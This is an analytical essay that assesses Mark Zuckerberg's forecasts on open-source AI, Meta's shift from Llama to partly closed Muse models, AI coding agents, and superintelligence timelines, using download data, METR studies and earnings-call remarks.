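Meta reported that Llama and its derivatives had been downloaded 650 million times by December 2024, a billion times by March 2025 and 1.2 billion times by that April. These figures show that many people were trying Llama and building on it, but not how many were using it. An automated system may download the same model every time it starts, and a company that downloads it once may serve millions of customers. Developers can't download closed models, so the figures also don't show whether they prefer open ones.

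They are more useful for comparing open models with each other. The main source is Hugging Face, the website where most developers share them, and its data show Llama losing its lead during 2025 to Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

- In late 2024, about half of the new models that developers adapted from existing ones on Hugging Face started from Llama. By the autumn of 2025 that share was about 15%, against more than 40% for Qwen, according to the *State of AI Report 2025*.
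- Shayne Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. Much of the rest went to models from individuals and community groups.
- Stanford researchers, in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), dated Qwen's overtaking of Llama in total downloads to September 2025.
- That December, Qwen had more downloads than Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI and five other developers combined, according to an analysis in January 2026 by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who tracks open models.

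The running total includes every download from Llama's best years, so developers must have switched to Qwen for new projects well before September. Alibaba released new Qwen models often, in many sizes, and mostly under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Llama 4 came only in large sizes, so students and hobbyists who had run the smaller Llama 3 models on their own computers had no Llama 4 model they could run.

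Hugging Face probably exaggerates Llama's decline among businesses. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, found in late 2025 that Llama was still the open model that large companies used most, but that open models' share of these companies' AI use had fallen from 19% to 11% in a year. Menlo has a large stake in Anthropic, which sells closed models, so its figures deserve some caution. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, open models handled about a third of the text by late 2025. Its customers like to switch between models, so they probably use open ones more than most developers do.

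Neither figure is close to a majority, so Zuckerberg's forecast that most developers would turn mainly to open models was wrong, at least on the timing he implied when he called Llama 3.1 the turning point. His forecast that open-source AI would become the industry standard was partly right. Open models are now a normal choice for developers who want control or low costs, as he said they would be, but closed models still handle most usage. He was wrong about Llama itself, which was the closest thing to a standard among open models for about two years, then lost that position just when he expected it to take over the industry.

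Zuckerberg's hope for an American standard was more of a goal than a forecast, and in August 2026 he was still describing it as something to achieve. He wrote that foreign labs had several advantages in open-source AI because American labs faced more restrictions on training data, and that American open models should become the best in the world. He opposed keeping foreign open models out of the United States, since that would leave Americans with worse AI. Instead, he wanted looser rules on training data and freedom to practise distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

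### The change of policy

Even before the letter, Zuckerberg had left himself room to stop releasing models. In an April 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he had not committed to releasing everything Meta made. He said Meta would not open a model if there were a qualitative change in what it could do and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible.

Zuckerberg first signalled a change in policy in a memo on superintelligence on 30 July 2025. He wrote that new safety concerns would require Meta to be "careful about what we choose to open source". *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* contrasted this with his earlier use of open release to set Llama apart from its competitors.

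Meta then kept its next major model closed. Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it "a clean break" from the Llama family. Zuckerberg promised the same day that there would be open Muse models too. The first, Muse Glimmer, came out on 10 August. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that it has 30 billion parameters, runs on a home computer with a single graphics card, and has an Apache 2.0 licence, which is more permissive than any Llama licence.

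Meta's best model, Muse Wonder, which launched on 12 October, is closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as the reasons for keeping it closed. Three days after the launch, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest Llama model Meta has released.

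| Model | Released | Terms | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed | Strong on health questions and images, weak at coding |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | Closed, with paid access for developers | Roughly second tier |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | By 10 August 2026 | Closed at first | – |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 | Among the best of its size, according to Meta |
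| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | Closed, best version limited to partners | Third on the Intelligence Index |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed, with paid access | Below Muse Wonder Full |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Closed, for subscribers to Meta's coding agent | Joint second on the Intelligence Index |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open weights, with commercial limits | Best American open model, according to Meta |
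| Muse Ember | 9 November 2026 | Closed, with paid access | Level with Anthropic's small model, at a third of the cost |

The research firm Artificial Analysis publishes the Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Muse Wonder Full later scored 56, two points below Claude Opus 5.5 and three above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). Muse Wonder Full is the stronger of the two Meta models, and its score is probably lower because Artificial Analysis revises the index from time to time. The ordinary Muse Wonder scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

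Meta had therefore regained much of the standing it lost with Llama 4. If Muse counts as Llama's successor, the forecast that Llama would lead the industry came closest to being true in October 2026. That was more than a year late, and nobody outside Meta can download the model.

### Why Meta closed its best models

Zuckerberg attributes the retreat to safety, and his explanation has some merit. A company can monitor how people use a closed model, fix it or withdraw it, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model extra safety training for this reason.

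But safety does not explain the timing well. *Life After Llama* described the first closed model, the original Muse Spark, as weak in coding and agentic work, meaning tasks that a model carries out over many steps. Those skills matter most for hacking. Six months later, Meta opened a more capable version of the same model. Better safety training may partly explain this, but it is hard to see how the weaker model could have been the qualitative change that Zuckerberg described in 2024.

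The commercial explanation fits better. In July 2026 Meta began charging developers for access to its models, which it had never done before, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Muse Wonder costs $4 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta could give Llama away because it did not sell access to models, which it now does.

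He had foreseen this problem in April 2024, when he told Patel that if the model itself became the product, opening it would be a "trickier economic calculation" because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. When an analyst asked about open source on the July 2025 earnings call, he again raised safety, but added that some models had become too large for most people to run and that Meta had to ask whether releasing them would mainly help competitors.

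Zuckerberg also changed his view of what a lead is worth. In 2024 he thought that opening a model gave away little, but in the August 2026 essay he called even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta promised that month to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2. It did so between two and just over three months after the closed version came out, when it already had three newer closed models. This is consistent with a company wanting to sell its latest work while keeping the goodwill of open-source developers.

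Another possible reason is that Meta had lost its lead among open models. Once developers had moved to Alibaba's Qwen, Meta could no longer expect them to build tools around its models for free, so it had less to lose by closing them than in 2024. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was even using Qwen, among other companies' open models, to help train what became Muse Spark. By itself, falling behind should have pushed Meta towards openness, since a developer that is behind has less to protect and more need of outside help, and that is roughly how DeepSeek and Alibaba won their users.

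Commercial interest is probably the main reason Meta retreated from open release, and Qwen's success made the decision easier. Safety may have been a bigger factor with Muse Wonder, which is more capable than any model Meta has released openly.

### Meta's defence

Meta maintains that nothing has changed, and Zuckerberg said on the July 2025 call that the company had always opened some of its models and kept others closed. He is right, and the April 2024 interview supports him, so he did not break a promise. But since Llama 2, in 2023, Meta had opened the best language models it released, and in the letter he had urged developers to build on Llama for the long term. He conceded some of this in August 2026, when he wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models".

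Closed models are harder to reconcile with the rest of that essay. Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous outcome would be leading labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. Meta doesn't keep Muse Wonder for itself, since anyone can pay to use it, and he promised everyone free or cheap access to superintelligence. A closed model can meet the standard of wide distribution if that means many people can use it.

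But Zuckerberg wanted a balance of power, and people who depend on Meta for their AI have little power over the company, which can raise the price, change how the model behaves or cut them off. He made this argument in 2024, when he told developers not to rely on a closed supplier. His plan to let Meta's board of directors approve safety criteria for releases would limit his own control but keep the decision inside the company.

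Muse Spark Open addresses part of the objection, because nobody can take it away from those who have downloaded it. But not everyone can run it yet. At one byte per parameter, it takes up about 816 gigabytes, and Meta suggests running it on two connected top-end Apple desktop computers. The licence also limits free use to "many developers".

People who worry more about losing control of AI would instead conclude that Meta was right to keep Muse Wonder closed, and would worry about the release of Muse Spark Open. Platformer criticised the essay for treating safety as a question of who holds power rather than whether anyone can control the systems.

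## 2025: AI as a mid-level engineer, and superintelligence "in sight"

In the first four months of 2025, while Meta was finishing and releasing Llama 4, Zuckerberg made four forecasts about AI that writes software. News reports often merged them into a prediction that AI would replace Meta's programmers, but he did not claim that in any of the four.

### Four claims about code

Zuckerberg made the first prediction on 10 January, on *The Joe Rogan Experience* podcast. He said that "probably in 2025" Meta and the other companies working on it would have "an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer". He added that the AI would be very expensive to run at first, and that over time AI engineers would build a lot of the code in Meta's apps "instead of people engineers" (Nolan, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks*). He gave no date for when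 AI engineers would take over that work.

He was more careful with investors on 29 January. According to Meta's transcript (2025), he expected 2025 to be the year when it "becomes possible to build" an agent with the coding and problem-solving abilities of a good mid-level engineer. He did not expect anyone to deploy one very widely that year, and said 2025 would lay the groundwork for "a much more dramatic change in '26 and beyond". He wanted the agent mainly for Meta's own research, and thought whichever company built one first would gain a meaningful advantage.

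The other two forecasts came out on 29 April. At LlamaCon, Meta's developer conference, Zuckerberg told Microsoft's Satya Nadella that AI would do "maybe half the development" in the next year. GeekWire (2025) took him to mean the development of Llama, while *Mark Zuckerberg wants AI to do half of Meta's coding by 2026* applied the figure to the whole company. He hedged the forecast with "sort of", "probably" and "I don't know", and he had no current figure for Meta.

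In his second interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg guessed that AI would write "most of the code that's going toward these efforts" within 12 to 18 months. The episode is titled "AI will write most Meta code in 18 months", but the transcript on the Dwarkesh Podcast site supports a narrower reading. He had just described a coding agent and a research agent meant to advance "Llama research specifically", so "these efforts" referred to Meta's AI research, which accounted for a small part of its code. He said the AI would take a goal, run tests, find problems and write better code than "the average very good person on the team", and he did not count autocomplete.

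| Date (2025) | Occasion | Claim | Scope | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Joe Rogan interview | Companies have an AI that is in effect a mid-level engineer | Meta and its rivals | End of 2025 ("probably") |
| 29 January | Earnings call | Such an agent becomes possible to build; bigger change follows | The industry | End of 2025; 2026 and beyond |
| 29 April | LlamaCon | AI does "maybe half the development" | Llama, or all of Meta | April 2026 |
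| 29 April | Dwarkesh Podcast | AI writes most of the code | Meta's AI research | October 2026 |

Sportskeeda's *Mark Zuckerberg makes dire prediction on AI replacing "mid-level engineers" by 2025* treated a forecast of having such an AI as a forecast of replacing people with it. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* (2025) did the same, and accused him of moving the goalposts when, in April, he gave a later date. But the January forecasts were about what an AI could do, and the April one was about how much of the code it would write. A company can have a capable agent well before the agent does most of the work. The headlines had some basis, since he had talked about AI engineers "instead of people engineers", but he gave no date for that.

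### What the job involves

A mid-level software engineer usually has a few years' experience and can take on a project lasting weeks without close supervision. Besides writing code, the engineer has to work out what a vague request requires, ask the right colleagues, choose a design that fits the existing system, review other people's changes, and respond when something breaks at night. The engineer also remembers what went wrong months earlier.

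The difference matters for scoring. On the earnings call, Zuckerberg named only "coding and problem-solving abilities", which an AI could have without being able to do the rest of an engineer's job. His phrase to Rogan, "effectively be" a mid-level engineer, suggests that the AI could do the whole job.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the first kind of ability with time horizons. It gives models software tasks, records how long skilled people take to do them, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon of any model was about an hour. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, reached nearly five hours, although METR's uncertainty range was from under two hours to more than twenty. At an 80% success rate, the model's horizon was only 27 minutes.

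By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). METR had switched to newer and harder tasks, so the numbers are not exactly comparable with earlier ones, but the growth is far too large for the change in tasks to explain. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

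These tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which makes the models look more capable than they are. Code in a real project also has to be readable and follow the project's conventions. METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. The agents that wrote the changes dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, the period the January forecasts cover.

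### The developer trial

METR also ran a randomised trial, which Joel Becker and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

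The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

This result is weak evidence against Zuckerberg's forecast, although critics of such forecasts often cite it. The trial used tools from the first half of 2025 and measured whether AI speeds up experts on code they know extremely well. A newly hired mid-level engineer might slow those experts down too. The more useful finding is that the developers badly misjudged their own speed, which casts doubt on any company's claims that rest on its programmers' own reports.

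METR started a second trial in August 2025 and published early results the following February. Ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and 47 new developers finished about 4% faster, though neither result ruled out the possibility that AI had no effect. By then, many developers refused to work without AI or did not submit the tasks they most wanted to use it for. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger and that the trial needed a different design.

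### Meta's own engineers

In January 2026 Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors that output per engineer had risen 30% since the beginning of 2025. Most of the gain came from agentic coding, which had jumped in the last quarter. According to Meta (2026), the output of the heaviest users of AI coding tools rose 80% in a year.

A 30% rise in output is like adding three engineers for every ten, a large gain for one year. But Li did not say how Meta measures output. If it counts code changes, the number would rise whenever AI makes changes easier to produce, even if they aren't useful. The heaviest users may also be people whose work suits AI unusually well.

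Output per engineer also doesn't measure the share of code that AI writes. Business Insider reported in early 2026 that one Meta engineering group wanted 65% of its engineers to write more than three quarters of their code with AI in the first half of the year. That was a target, and code written "with AI" can include code a person mostly wrote.

Some of the AI behind these gains belonged to other companies. In July 2026 Li listed "third-party AI token costs" among the main reasons Meta's expenses had grown 55% in a year. She gave no amount and did not say how much was for coding. But the bill was large enough for her to name it alongside salaries and data centres, and Meta would have had much less reason to pay it if it had a first-rate coding model of its own.

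Meta's headcount does not show whether AI replaced engineers, because the figures cover all staff. The total rose 6% during 2025, the year the AI engineer was due, to more than 78,800. In May 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of the total, and by 30 September it had 66,775 employees, according to Veiga. Li gave investors no reason for the cut when she reported it.

AI could have contributed in two ways. It might have done some of the work, as Zuckerberg suggested in January 2026 when he said that talented individuals were finishing projects that used to need big teams. Or, even if AI had not replaced any employees, Meta might have needed the money for AI, since its expenses were growing about twice as fast as its revenue.

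Zuckerberg does not expect AI to reduce employment overall. In August 2026 he predicted "more employment over time rather than less", again without giving a date. According to Newsday (2025), he had said at LlamaCon that large productivity gains would have to show up in GDP, and that this would take "many years".

### Scoring the coding forecasts

By the end of 2025, the industry had only partly met the January forecasts. The best agents could often do half a day's well-specified programming, but they failed too often to count as an engineer who could work on a project unsupervised. Zuckerberg's forecast on the earnings call was more accurate than the one in the Rogan interview, because on the call he described only coding and problem-solving.

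Zuckerberg's prediction for 2025 was wrong about Meta's own models. He had told Rogan that "we at Meta" would have an AI that could work as a mid-level engineer. But Meta's best model was still Llama 4, and Goldman (2026) wrote in *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* that the company had fallen behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that year. Although Meta could rent such an AI from another company, Zuckerberg had told investors that the advantage would go to the company that built it.

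By late 2026 the industry had reached the standard Zuckerberg set on the call, less than a year late. Agents now often finish programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. They still don't do everything a mid-level engineer does, so his broader prediction on Rogan's podcast is still partly right. Meta's models probably met the narrower standard in October 2026, when Muse Wonder brought the company close to the leading labs again. Zuckerberg was right that the change would be more dramatic from 2026.

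The LlamaCon forecast can't be checked because nobody agrees on how to measure half of "development", which includes deciding what to build. The deadline for the Dwarkesh forecast was October 2026. Given what other labs were doing, that forecast is probably true if it means the quantity of code, but nobody outside Meta can confirm it without a figure for the company's AI research. The claim about quality is even harder to test. Jessica Taylor rejected lines of code as a relevant measure in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such forecasts, when she marked a similar prediction by Dario Amodei of Anthropic false.

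### "In sight"

On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg put Meta's AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alexandr Wang, who had run the data-labelling company Scale AI, became head of the division. Nat Friedman took charge of products and applied research, and Shengjia Zhao became chief scientist. In an internal memo that Fortune (2025) obtained, Zuckerberg wrote that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight".

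In a public memo on 30 July 2025, which VentureBeat reprinted, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence "is now in sight". As evidence, he said Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", slowly but undeniably. On an earnings call the same day, he defined superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way", according to Meta's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

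Zuckerberg's phrase "in sight" sets no deadline. Superintelligence could still be a short or long way off, or never be reached. He came closest to a date in the memo when he called the rest of the decade the likely "decisive period" for the technology's path, but that doesn't mean superintelligence will exist by 2030.

On the call he said superintelligence would shape Meta's systems over "a few years" rather than "a quarter or two". Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025) reported this as a prediction that superintelligence itself was years rather than quarters away. The summary is reasonable, but it turns a remark about planning inside Meta into a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

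As an example of self-improvement, Zuckerberg said on the call that teams had adapted Llama 4 into agents that helped improve the Facebook algorithm, "in low volume" (Meta, 2025). Self-improvement could lead to superintelligence if an AI system's improvements made it better at making further improvements. These agents were improving a different system, and making Facebook's recommendations better does not make the agents better at making improvements.

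He had explained to Patel in April why even this might go slowly. Meta's advertising team had tried to automate its experiments, and found that it already had more good ideas than it could test. Each test needed computing power and hundreds of thousands or millions of users. AI-generated ideas would help only once they were better than the best ideas already waiting to be tested. By July 2026, according to Li, Meta's agents were launching more changes to its recommendations than before, but she gave no number.

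There would be good evidence that superintelligence was in sight if each new model cut the time or computing power needed to build the next, with people contributing less each time. Another sign would be steadily fewer mental tasks that people still do better than AI. When an analyst asked what he tracked, Zuckerberg named the quality of Meta's people and models, how fast its other AI systems improved, and how much its leading models contributed to that improvement. The last measure would be the most informative, if Meta published it.

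One forecast from the July call had an approximate date. Zuckerberg said Meta was making good progress on Llama 4.1 and 4.2, and that its next generation of models would "push the frontier in the next year or so". Meta released neither Llama model. Muse Wonder, which he called "our first frontier model", came out fourteen and a half months after the call. The timing fits "or so", but the model caught up with the frontier more than it pushed it, so the forecast was partly right.

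### "In the next few years"

Zuckerberg was firmer in 2026, when he wrote in "The Future is for Everyone", his long essay of 10 August, that "in the next few years, people will be able to use superintelligence". Meta's copy of the essay is undated, but it matches the text that news reports quoted in August. The essay is easy to confuse with an op-ed he told investors about on a 29 July call. The two probably shared material, because he used almost the same words on that call about distributing superintelligence widely.

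Zuckerberg had also said "a few years" in July 2025. If he meant the same number of years both times, the expected date slipped by a year, but he may have meant fewer the second time, in which case it didn't slip. Five years is a generous reading of "a few", so the 2026 forecast comes due in August 2031 and would fail if no such system were available by then.

Three months after the essay, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which prompted Wang's warning. The proof is strong evidence that AI can surpass people at some of the hardest thinking they do, and it makes "a few years" much more plausible than it was in 2025. But Zuckerberg defined superintelligence as surpassing people "in every way". *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) reported that same month that the best models still made mistakes on questions people find easy.

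Other forecasters use different milestones. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and head of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. His co-founder Shane Legg gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg (November 2026). By this he means an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

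| Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, August 2026 | People can use AI that surpasses humans in every way | "The next few years" |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 to 2029 |
| Legg, November 2026 | Typical human cognitive abilities | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Experts, April and May 2026 | Better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050 (median) |
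| Superforecasters, April and May 2026 | The same | 2047 (median) |

Zuckerberg's milestone is the hardest in the table, yet his date is close to those of Hassabis and Legg, so he is probably the most optimistic of the three. Different definitions explain only part of the gap between his date and the panel's. Superintelligence in his sense would also outperform top professionals, so anyone who expects it by 2031 must think the panel's date is more than fifteen years too late. The panel's median dates also assume that the milestone comes this century, which makes them earlier than they would be if they included panelists' doubts about that.

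The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and might give earlier dates now. Hassabis had set a different test in 2025, though. He wanted AI to invent a conjecture as important as the Riemann hypothesis, not just prove existing ones, so the Riemann proof doesn't pass.

Zuckerberg defended his optimism on the July 2025 call by saying that the fastest assumptions about AI had so far been the most accurate. But Taylor found that most predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, though she noted that people who make bold short-term predictions tend to be optimists. One forecast she marked false gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, in 2025. A model from a rival of OpenAI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, eleven months after the deadline.
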